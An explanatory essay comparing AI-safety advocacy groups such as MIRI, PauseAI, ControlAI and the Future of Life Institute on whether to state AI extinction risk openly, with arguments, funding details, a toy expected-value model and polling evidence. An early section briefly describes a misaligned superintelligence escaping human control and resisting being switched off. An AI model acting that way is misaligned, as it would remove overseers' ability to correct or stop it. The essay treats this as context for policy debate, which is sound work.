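# Stating AI extinction risk outright or leading with other concerns: what each has cost advocacy groups

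## The groups compared and how each presents AI risk

Several non-profit groups campaign for governments to restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Some, called *open groups*, tell the public and politicians that AI could kill everyone, and give this as their main reason for acting, in meetings as well as on their websites. Others have the same worry but lead with something else, which is called *moderated framing*. They may use *near-term framing*, which focuses on harms already visible, such as job loss, harm to children or the cost of data centres. Or they may use *security framing*, which focuses on cyberattacks, weapons, rival states or critical infrastructure. The two camps disagree about the *cost of candor*, which is how much more credibility, support or access (a hearing from decision-makers) a group loses by stating the danger outright than if it had opened with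 something milder.

### Extinction risk and superintelligence

Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans. The worry is mainly about *superintelligence*, AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Several leading companies are openly trying to build it.

The reasoning starts with how modern AI systems are built. Engineers train a system by adjusting a vast number of internal values until its outputs look right, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from those values what the system will do in a new situation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, describes such systems as "grown, not crafted", a phrase it repeated in an appeal to donors (MIRI 2025). Getting such a system to pursue the goals its makers intend is the problem of *alignment*, and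 there is no widely accepted solution for systems more capable than the people checking them. If a superintelligent system with the wrong goals escaped control, people could not outplan it or count on switching it off.

Two public statements carried this worry well beyond specialists. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the first, its *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The statement is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, and the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). The Center explained in a preamble that it kept the text short because people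 find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement would let them see how many experts share that concern.

The sentence contains no *ask*, the policy that a group requests. A signatory could favour a treaty, a licensing scheme or nothing in particular, and the company heads who signed went on building AI. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour note in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that no later statement has been signed by both top AI scientists and the chief executives of the top companies.

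The second statement makes a specific demand and gives extinction much less room. On 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely. By July 2026, FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The statement's introduction lists economic obsolescence, loss of freedom, dignity and control, and national security risks before "even potential human extinction".

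People could sign without holding the most pessimistic view. In the launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (now listed on the institute's site as Hardin, 2026), Bengio spoke of advancing safely toward superintelligence once scientists know how to design systems that cannot harm people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures.

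The campaigners also define superintelligence differently. The FLI statement defines it as systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the announcement uses "most". ControlAI, a British and American campaign group, defines it on its website as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Because ControlAI's definition does not mention cognitive tasks, a law based on it could cover different systems from a law based on FLI's.

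### The open groups

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI under another name in 2000, originally to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky had assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He had dropped that assumption by about 2003, and for most of the next two decades the institute worked on understanding the alignment problem and building a research field around it. In December 2020 its leaders conceded that their main research push, begun in 2017, had largely failed.

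MIRI dates its turn to policy and public communication to 2023, though it did not set out the new strategy until early 2024, the year it began enlarging its communications team. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. After ChatGPT's release, they had also seen the public and policymakers take talk of extinction more seriously than they expected. One staff member, in a dissent attached to the announcement, wrote that she thought the institute's advantage still lay in research, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators, government scientists and AI laboratories were needed more than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

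In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI called for a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. As a fallback, it asked governments to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop development later if they decide to. Advisers had urged the staff to stay inside the Overton window, the range of positions politicians can voice without being dismissed. The staff replied that they wanted to "shatter" it. They also ruled out spending on protests. In August 2025, MIRI's home page began "The AI industry is racing toward a precipice", and the next sentence gave human extinction as the default consequence of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September.

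The institute expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and had roughly seven people on communications. Its winter fundraiser, the first in six years, fell well short of its $6 million target. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes as the vehicle of the investor Jaan Tallinn, added $1.6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists larger, later gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Stating extinction risk outright did not deter these donors, but people who give to MIRI have mostly accepted its argument already, so their reaction is weak evidence of how anyone else would react.

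Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a protest movement, in May 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference database. The database lists 16 national chapters and puts PauseAI's total funding at $715,000 up to December 2025. If that figure is right, MIRI spent about ten times as much in one year as PauseAI had raised in total. The Dutch foundation behind PauseAI dates from February 2024 and aims to mitigate "the most catastrophic risks of AI". PauseAI claims more than 1,000 members in an undated tally.

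PauseAI makes a milder demand than MIRI. It proposes a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems, and its volunteers protest, hand out flyers and lobby for it. Its message is also somewhat broader. The group sums up its page on risks as "AI threatens our democracy, our technology, and our species", with the species last, and it has pages on hacking and environmental damage as well as extinction.

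PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own leadership, divides its work between building a grassroots movement and lobbying. In *AMA PauseAI US needs money*, its founder, Elmore, budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries, by far the largest cost. Elmore described the aim as showing officials that countries can cooperate "to simply not build AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that roughly matches people across most tasks.

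ControlAI is now the most narrowly focused of the groups that state extinction risk openly. It began work in October 2023 under Andrea Miotti and had run three campaigns by mid-2024, including one against deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people). It has worked only on extinction risk since the end of 2024. Miotti and colleagues write that staff count a politician's public declaration as a result only if it refers to extinction risk or to preventing superintelligence, and that they treat time spent promoting concerns about job loss or AI ethics as a failure.

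ControlAI's home page opens with "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war", followed by a call to prohibit superintelligent AI. In 2025 the group had fewer than 15 staff, who mostly briefed legislators. More than 100 legislators support its British campaign. The group wants $50 million a year, and estimates that even with that money it would have around a 10 percent chance of winning an international ban, a figure it says comes mostly from gut feeling.

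The groups also differ in legal form. ControlAI's *About Us* lists it as a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a non-profit that may lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. MIRI is a 501(c)(3), a charity with tighter limits on lobbying, and its leaders have said that this restricts their policy work. If ControlAI gets more meetings with legislators than MIRI, tax law may explain some of the difference.

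### Groups that open with something else

Groups may talk about jobs or children for different reasons. A group with *different priorities* sincerely thinks present harms matter most, so its silence about extinction hides nothing. A group using *selective emphasis* thinks extinction is the larger danger and says so to anyone who asks, but opens with jobs because listeners respond to them. A group practising *concealment* denies or hides its fear of extinction. Moderated framing covers selective emphasis and concealment but not different priorities. The distinction matters when tallying results, because a victory for people who never worried about extinction is no evidence of what MIRI would gain by softening its message. The opening message alone doesn't show which case applies, since all three can produce the same leaflet.

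The Seismic Foundation has helped make a public case for leading with concerns other than extinction. It worked with Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, to produce *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on how to mobilise people over AI. In a test of messages on 1,063 respondents, jobs and children did best and existential risk came last. The paper recommends organising around such everyday concerns to create "policy demand" for measures that reduce AI risks. This looks like selective emphasis, and it is done openly. But the executive summary ranks messages by how well they mobilise people, not the dangers themselves, so it leaves open whether Seismic considers extinction the most serious danger.

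The Center for AI Safety is easier to classify because it organised the 2023 statement. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, asked governments to confront the threat to human existence and also address malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment. If the Center's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, opens a meeting with cyberattacks or chips, it is emphasising selectively, and any legislator can look up the Center's view on extinction risk. Tallinn has funded this group too. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety, Action Fund* records $1 million from him in 2024, although the source entry beside the record lists the parent Center as the recipient.

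Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, two American groups active on AI legislation, are harder to classify because their place in the comparison depends on whether their leaders privately put extinction first. If so, they are among the best test cases, but if the leaders are more concerned about present harms, the groups don't belong in the comparison. Campaign material on children or national security can't settle this, and until there is better information about the leaders' views, the groups' record is weak evidence for or against moderated framing.

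The open groups suspect that many others conceal their views. MIRI claimed in 2024 that many people at other organisations agree with it in private and give "the watered-down version" in public. It named nobody, and it benefits from the contrast. Miotti and colleagues give a named example, though from a company. A US senator asked Altman whether he had been thinking of jobs when he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. On their account, Altman did not correct this interpretation and talked about employment. Since he signed the extinction statement, this looks more like evasion on one occasion than concealment.

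| Group | Opening message | Ask | Tactic | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Superintelligence leads to human extinction by default | Worldwide halt to frontier AI development | Book, media, briefings, draft treaty | Dustin Moskovitz, an anonymous donor, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| PauseAI | AI threatens democracy, technology and the human species | Temporary pause on training the most powerful general systems | Protests, flyers, volunteer lobbying | Donations, $715,000 in total to December 2025 |
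| ControlAI | Extinction risk on par with nuclear war | Prohibition of superintelligence | Briefings of legislators, advertising, emails from constituents | Seeks gifts of $100,000 or more |
| Future of Life Institute | A list of harms from economic obsolescence to extinction | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support | Public statements, polls, campaigns | — |
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | Extinction as a global priority, beside pandemics and nuclear war | None in the 2023 statement | Expert statement, lobbying | Jaan Tallinn |
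| Seismic Foundation and partners | Jobs and children | Structural measures to reduce AI risks | Message testing, public mobilisation | — |

### Mixed cases

FLI fits neither camp well. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, says in an endorsement on ControlAI's website that no threat to humanity is more urgent than uncontrolled AI, which is close to what an open group would say. Yet FLI's 2025 statement lists extinction last. In March 2026 the institute announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to protect families from dangerous AI companion apps, chatbots that people use for company.

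ControlAI's main example, its *Campaign Statement* for British legislators, also mixes extinction risk with other concerns. It begins by presenting the risk of extinction as a global priority. It then praises specialised AI for boosting growth, warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but not a prohibition. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) also uses a security framing, describing the supporters as a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a national security threat.

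A group that states extinction risk bluntly does not necessarily make larger demands. ControlAI mentions extinction in the first sentence of its British text, but requests regulation that, according to the text, the government had already promised. FLI mentions extinction at the end of a list and demands a prohibition. A member of the House of Lords who supports ControlAI's text has therefore not endorsed a ban, and a pastor who signed FLI's may have been thinking mainly about jobs.

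## Arguments for and against stating extinction risk outright

Campaigners in both camps want politicians to act on the same danger. They disagree about how people react when they hear that AI could kill everyone, and about what people will support if they never hear it. Most published arguments come from the campaigners themselves and rely on anecdotes from private meetings.

### The case for candor

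Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on the MIRI book, had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim anyone made was that future AIs might help Iran build nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger. He feared that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, would lead to a superintelligence that wipes out humanity, and he thought the process could start within three years. Soares is an advocate and does not name the official. He adds that colleagues sometimes tell him such officials are only saying what their supporters want to hear.

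Soares argues in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the book's website, that people notice evasion. When advocates talk about a problem they privately consider secondary, their arguments tend not to quite hold together, because their reasons for ranking it second still apply. Listeners decide that the advocates are either confused or hiding something, and trust them less either way. MIRI gave a similar reason for its bluntness in 2024, describing audiences as numb to politics as usual and quick to spot manipulation.

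Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters, some of them his friends, to write openly about extinction and design the bill around it, but they did not. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson from remarks by Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would set the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. Both men discussed AI as an ordinary industry. Soares writes that if the drafters really expected everyone to die, asking for annual reports would look "fishy".

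Soares admits that the veto is consistent with both readings. In the comments below his essay, a critic asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, and suggested that the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it would not have. Soares answered that, as he remembers it, he had told the drafters that an explicit bill would be less likely to pass but would do more good to the public conversation, and would matter far more if it did pass. He warned that this memory might be hindsight. His answer still concedes that candor can lose votes in the short run, and it makes the case for candor depend on what those votes would have achieved.

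Soares also objects that softened messages win support for the wrong policy. A rule against deepfakes does little to stop a company from building superintelligence, and the same is true of most measures against bioterrorism. He grants that the problems overlap in places, but thinks the world is very unlikely to respond adequately by accident to a danger nobody has described to it. MIRI similarly argues that politicians form coalitions by trading concessions, so they will weaken a bill meant to keep humanity alive as they would any other unless they understand its purpose. Soares adds that an advocate who spends a year on bioweapons and then announces that everyone is going to die may exasperate the official who listened the first time.

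Finally, Soares argues that people take social cues from the speaker, so advocates who present extinction risk as an embarrassing fringe belief will find it treated as one. He recommends speaking as though the concern were sensible and widely shared, and pointing to the Nobel laureates and company heads who have voiced it. If enough people do this, a politician can repeat the claim without looking odd. He insists that this does not require rudeness. An advocate can tell a senator that the two of them don't have to agree to work together where their interests overlap, as long as the advocate has plainly named the main problem.

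Soares argues that people who tried candor while signalling that their views were shameful and weird have not given it a fair test. He may be right, but this reasoning allows almost any failure to be blamed on delivery. Another commenter objected that speakers should not treat a belief as obvious when the listener finds it contentious, because the listener will wonder whether the speaker takes them for an idiot and will feel less free to push back. Soares agreed that speakers should take account of what their listeners believe.

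Nate Soares argues for stating the risk outright, and his main evidence is the advance praise for the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But cold emails to celebrities got few replies, and most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. The members of Congress who praised the book in private had not endorsed it in public. The praise shows that some serious people will publicly support a blunt warning, but it is weaker evidence of how legislators will respond.

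### Whether politicians need persuading

ControlAI has a simpler explanation for why candor should work. Alfour (2026), who devised the group's main campaign, argues in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* that most politicians have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. The campaign's method, according to ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, is to design policies against the development of superintelligence and then inform everyone relevant in the democratic process. Alfour divides this work into attention, information, persuasion and action. Cold emails get a legislator's attention, and a briefing in person supplies the information. ControlAI mostly skips persuasion because legislators already want to stay alive. The hard part is then finding something useful that an individual legislator can do.

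Alfour and Soares recommend much the same behaviour for different reasons. If ignorance is the whole problem, a flat, factual briefing should work about as well as a brave one, whereas Soares would expect the speaker's confidence to make a real difference. Alfour also writes that once every politician knows about the risk, it may be reasonable to start thinking about practical deals.

Before the campaign began, he says, many policy experts warned that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction or binding regulation. By early 2026, 112 British legislators had backed a statement on both. One reader commented that only 35 of them were among the 650 members of the House of Commons. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The reader looked up five of the 35 and found one who had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other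 four, the reader found either nothing on AI or only remarks about deepfakes and the climate effects of data centres. The reader also pointed to a motion about AI chatbots that 33 MPs had signed that month, which suggests that MPs sign statements critical of AI quite readily.

Alfour replied that he was showing that the experts had been wrong about what politicians would tolerate, not measuring the campaign's effects. The signatures do support that narrower claim. Another commenter argued that politicians may need only attention and information to sign a vague statement, but that to pass a law that stops companies from making a lot of money, they must accept the worldview behind it. This seems to me the more serious problem. Persuasion may look easy because ControlAI has so far asked only for regulation that the government had already promised.

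Alfour also argues that people who work on AI policy and believe in extinction risk have a duty to say so, whether or not it helps. He presents the British results mainly to reassure people who share this intuition but were told that honesty was bound to fail.

### The case for moderation

The most direct drawback of stating extinction risk outright is lost access. MIRI expects some of this and acknowledges that it "may be discounted or uninvited in the short term". Its advisers had recommended building up status and credibility rather than using them up by seeming weird. A self-described outsider complains in the forum post *AI Safety Policy Won’t Go On Like This* that strategies for not getting killed are about the least attractive thing anyone can offer in politics, and wants the movement to reframe its case.

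Stating extinction risk outright may also leave listeners feeling helpless. One reader of Soares's essay, a biomedicine graduate who had followed the subject since the 2023 extinction statement, said that people engage with a post about AI risk and then give up because they see nothing they can do. He thought a movement should start with job losses, deepfakes and the concentration of power, win something, and move on to extinction once people had some momentum.

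Another commenter had held almost the same theory at PauseAI and abandoned it after about a year. He had expected people who joined for other reasons to become concerned about extinction later, just as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But when the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody took it up, and campaigns on copyright got little attention. He now wants PauseAI to lead with extinction in everything it does. This is one person's account of a few efforts by a small organisation, and he admits he doesn't know why they failed. Still, the efforts he describes failed at the first stage of the gradual approach, which is recruiting people through other concerns.

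Some critics worry about partisan capture, in which a political party or faction adopts an issue and its opponents reject it for that reason. *The Current AI Strategic Landscape*, another forum post, warns that AI safety will almost inevitably become a contest between left and right, and that this would cause serious trouble. Leicht, a policy writer, argues in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that campaigners who rouse the public to pressure policymakers won't be able to control the forces they set off. The piece was published in September 2025, two weeks before the MIRI book, which it cites as one sign of such an effort.

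These warnings don't clearly favour moderated framing. Leicht objects to mass mobilisation, which a group can attempt with any message, and near-term issues have their own factions. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, residents protesting against a data centre and researchers writing about the singularity. A group that recruits all of them will have to take sides in disputes unrelated to superintelligence. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that unrelated political positions reduce the movement's credibility with people who don't already agree with it. An essay in Leicht's newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, warns that transparent political opportunism can hurt AI policy with both American parties, which is close to what Soares says about evasion. However, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*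 suggests that the field may need a broader base to get what it wants.

Moderates can also appeal to honesty. A commenter on MIRI's strategy put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20 percent, and believed that several people at MIRI put it above 80 percent if there is no global pause, so it would be dishonest of him to repeat MIRI's message. One of Soares's critics, arguing from the point of view of someone who puts the risk at 25 percent, said that such a person can't simply announce that the race to superintelligence must stop, because a badly designed stop could make things worse. He compared such an announcement to Iranian leftists' demand for an end to the Shah's regime when they didn't control what would replace it.

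Soares thinks people focus so much on the difference between 25 and 90 percent that they forget either figure makes the present race reckless. Uncertainty justifies stating a lower number or making a more cautious demand, but not talking about jobs instead. Soares also doesn't advise stressing that the danger is unlikely but enormous. Another commenter noted that people hear arguments of that form all the time and have learned to ignore them. Most people who worry about AI also don't believe the chance is tiny.

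### Whether the warning recruits people to build AI

Landau-Taylor (2025) attacks both camps in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, published in Palladium. Landau-Taylor argues that to warn that superintelligence could kill everyone, campaigners have to convince people that it can be built and would be immensely powerful, and some of those people will want to build it. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) had already accused people who warn of extinction of doing their best to accelerate the technology.

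Landau-Taylor cites the early history of DeepMind and OpenAI as evidence. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, had donated to MIRI under its earlier name and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn was another critical early investor. OpenAI's founders drew on Yudkowsky's arguments about the power of machine intelligence, and a Future of Life Institute conference inspired them more immediately. In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (2025), Keach Hagey supports part of this account, crediting Yudkowsky with inspiring a DeepMind co-founder and helping the company reach Thiel. Landau-Taylor also recalls asking leading figures in the movement in 2013, including the head of MIRI at the time, whether their campaign might speed up the research they feared, and says they agreed that it might.

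He expects the same thing to happen with governments. He predicts that if campaigners convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, it will fund military AI research, as it has done with other powerful technologies.

The history is fairly persuasive about the 2010s, when a handful of believers could decide whether a laboratory existed. It is weaker evidence of what one more warning would do now, because AI companies no longer need fears of doomsday to attract investors and engineers, as a commenter notes in the forum discussion *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech*. The prediction about governments is harder to dismiss, but it applies at least as strongly to security framing. An official who hears that AI will decide the contest with China has a more obvious reason to start a military programme than one who hears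 that it will kill Americans and Chinese alike. Landau-Taylor also blames the Center for AI Safety and Americans for Responsible Innovation, as well as PauseAI. Only campaigns that stick to harms such as job loss or chatbots for children largely escape the objection, since they needn't claim that superintelligence is possible.

He also doubts that delay would help, because American institutions are getting worse and a later government might handle the technology less competently. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to an excerpt from *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argued that most people who want to buy time want it for technical work on alignment, which accumulates regardless of the government's competence. Another commenter doubted that even a hundred years of such work would be enough.

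### A simple model of the choice

A rough calculation shows which of these claims matter most. The results of a group that states extinction risk outright depend on whether anyone listens, whether those listeners then support the group, and how much the policy they support would help. The results of a group that leads with other concerns depend on the same three things, but the group also risks losing trust if people discover what it is really worried about.

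Open value = chance of a hearing × chance of support × worth of the policy then backed

Moderated value = chance of a hearing × chance of support × worth of the policy then backed − (chance of exposure × loss on exposure)

Suppose that an open group gets a hearing 20 percent of the time, wins support in half of those cases, and asks for a policy worth 10 points. Its expected value is 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.0. A moderated group gets a hearing 50 percent of the time and wins support in 60 percent of those cases, but for a policy worth only 4 points. Its expected value, before accounting for exposure, is 0.5 × 0.6 × 4 = 1.2. If exposure would lose it 4 points, a 5 percent chance of exposure lowers its expected value by 0.2, making the two groups equal. Above 5 percent, the open group does better. These numbers are invented, and small changes to them can reverse the result.

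| Invented case | Open value | Moderated value before exposure | Moderation stops paying when exposure exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1.0 | 1.2 | 5% |
| Open group gets a hearing 10% of the time | 0.5 | 1.2 | 17.5% |
| Open group gets a hearing 30% of the time | 1.5 | 1.2 | It never pays |
| Moderated policy is worth 3 points | 1.0 | 0.9 | It never pays |
| Exposure costs 1 point | 1.0 | 1.2 | 20% |

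If ControlAI is right, groups that state extinction risk outright should get many more meetings than their advisers expected, and most legislators who attend a briefing should end up supporting them. Soares would expect exposure to be common and damaging for groups that soften their message, and the policies they win to be worth little. Moderates expect outspoken groups to lose meetings and to win less support from people who do listen, because alarm makes listeners feel helpless or party loyalty puts them off. They also expect modest laws to be worth having. One of Soares's critics thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover even though it fell far short of what was needed.

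Landau-Taylor's objection is that advocacy could do harm. If governments end up backing a military race to superintelligence, advocates do more damage as they gain access or become more persuasive.

The more a group has hidden, the more it loses if exposed. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement under its own name, so it has little left to expose. A group that has denied its concern about extinction has much more to lose. The chance of exposure also builds up over time. At 2 percent a year, it reaches nearly 6 percent over a three-year campaign, which is past the threshold in the starting example.

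The model assumes each group works alone, though one group's bluntness may make another's requests look reasonable or extreme. It includes no penalty for open groups when a warning seems to have failed, and it assigns no value to honesty for its own sake, which is much of Alfour's reason for stating the risk outright.

### Why the existing groups are a poor experiment

The obvious way to fill in the numbers is to compare what open and moderated groups have achieved. But the groups differ in too many other ways:

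- **Message and ask.** MIRI talks about extinction and wants a worldwide halt. A group that opens with children's safety usually wants something far smaller. If the second group wins more laws, the size of the request could be the whole explanation.
- **Tactic.** ControlAI briefs legislators in private, PauseAI protests in the street and MIRI published a book. A politician who avoids protesters may have no objection to what is on their placards.
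- **Country.** ControlAI's best-known results come from Britain, where a backbencher can sign a statement at little cost. SB 1047 had to get past a governor in the state where many AI companies are based.
- **Money.** MIRI has far more of it than PauseAI, and money pays for the staff who get meetings.
- **Timing.** Listeners in 2026 have seen far more capable AI than listeners in 2023. One of Soares's critics attributes the new openness in Washington almost entirely to this. Soares gives more credit to people who spoke bluntly, and notes that congressional staff were already receptive in the summer of 2023. Even so, his friend who helped draft SB 1047 points out that courage working in 2025 does not mean it would have worked in 2023.

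The groups also affect one another's results. Alfour's critic found only one speech by an MP on superintelligence, and it relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Alfour counts such organisations among the diversions from honest advocacy, but their findings seem to have helped his campaign's argument.

In a clean test, one organisation would write to legislators in one country during the same few weeks, with the same staff and the same request. It would randomly assign each legislator an email opening with either extinction or cyberattacks, then record who replied, who agreed to meet and who later took a public position. By the usual statistical standards, about 40 legislators in each group would be enough to distinguish a 20 percent meeting rate from a 50 percent one. Distinguishing 20 percent from 30 percent would take nearly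 300 in each group, or nearly 600 in total, which is most of the House of Commons.

However, holding the request fixed would not test Soares's view fairly, because he thinks the message and the request have to match. A better design would use four versions, pairing each opening once with a modest reporting rule and once with a ban on superintelligence. If he is right, the version that warns of extinction but asks only for annual reports should do especially badly, because he calls that combination fishy. To measure how much support the organisation would lose if its main concern came out, it could later tell half of the legislators who had received the cyberattack email that this concern was extinction, and see how many withdrew their support.

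Even this experiment would measure only hearings, support and the damage from exposure. It could not show how valuable the resulting policy was, because there would be no identical country without the law to compare against.

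## How the public responds to extinction messages

Researchers can test messages on the public much more easily than on legislators, because they can recruit thousands of people online and show them different texts. Several teams have done this, but they measured different outcomes, and campaigners sometimes cite a result about one outcome as if it settled the question for another.

The public's response to an extinction message includes four separate outcomes. Concern is how dangerous people think AI is. Support for regulation is whether they would back a rule, and willingness to act is whether they would sign a petition, write to a representative or attend a meeting to get one. Trust is whether they think the speaker is honest and knows the subject. Someone may leave a lecture convinced that AI could kill everyone and tell a pollster that governments should regulate it, but never write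 to anyone about it and still distrust the lecturer.

### Concern

In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the extinction warning that the Center for AI Safety had published two months earlier, which the poll quoted word for word (cited in Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). That is a high figure for a claim that advisers have called too weird for politics. But the warning calls extinction risk "a global priority", so respondents could agree without ranking it above any other concern.

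The best experimental evidence on how extinction messages affect concern comes from the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. In three experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit. People who read the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe. The headlines probably caused this increase, because participants were assigned to them at random.

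Wilson, who wants AI safety groups to do more public outreach, describes a pilot in which 79 percent of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risk. This is much weaker evidence, because people asked whether something they just read alarmed them can guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Soares surveyed the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about his book with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions at the end. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies carry on largely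 unimpeded. They picked one of seven ranges, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent.

Kestin and Soares could match answers from both surveys for 89 of the roughly 180 people in the room. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. How much people changed their estimates depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

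| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.)

The bottom row is only weak evidence against Soares because it covers two people. If two people changed their minds at random, both would move down a quarter of the time. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to follow the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models trained on human writing may have a head start in understanding human values. A more ordinary explanation is that the experts already knew the case, which would also explain the pattern in the rest of the table.

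The audience was very different from the public. They had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and before Soares spoke, 93 percent of them agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40 percent agreed with the same sentence. The second survey's sample may have been even more selective, because forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they found the talk unconvincing.

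The survey also had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions twice without hearing the talk. The talk may have changed people's minds, but their answers may also have shifted because they spent an hour thinking about a question they usually ignore, or because they sensed which answer others in the room expected. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the social pressure and point out that anonymous answers reduce it. A fairer test would randomly send half of the registrants to a different lecture of the same length and survey everyone again a month later.

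The Harvard figures fit the claim that newcomers find a blunt warning persuasive, and they show that this warning did not drive a receptive audience away. They provide very little evidence about people who would never have come. Soares also had an obvious interest in the result.

It is harder to tell whether concern in the whole population is rising or falling. Some of the case for near-term framing rests on a figure attributed to the Seismic Foundation, whose survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries supposedly found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, while warnings about extinction multiplied. This doesn't fit Seismic's own account in *From catastrophic to concrete*, where Philip Trippenbach and his three co-authors date the fieldwork to June 2025. A survey done once can't measure a two-year change, so at least one number must come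 from another source, probably a survey that asked a different question.

Changing the question could easily produce a drop of this size. If a pollster asks people whether they are concerned about losing control of AI, 60 percent may say yes, but perhaps a third of the same people will pick it when asked to choose their three biggest worries about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the Seismic survey, along with other polling, for the opposite conclusion, that concern about loss of control is "holding steady" at around 60 percent. Unless someone can produce matching questions for both dates, the halving shouldn't count as evidence against extinction messages. The steady figure is weak evidence in their favor too, since concern has stayed roughly the same through several years of prominent warnings.

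### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

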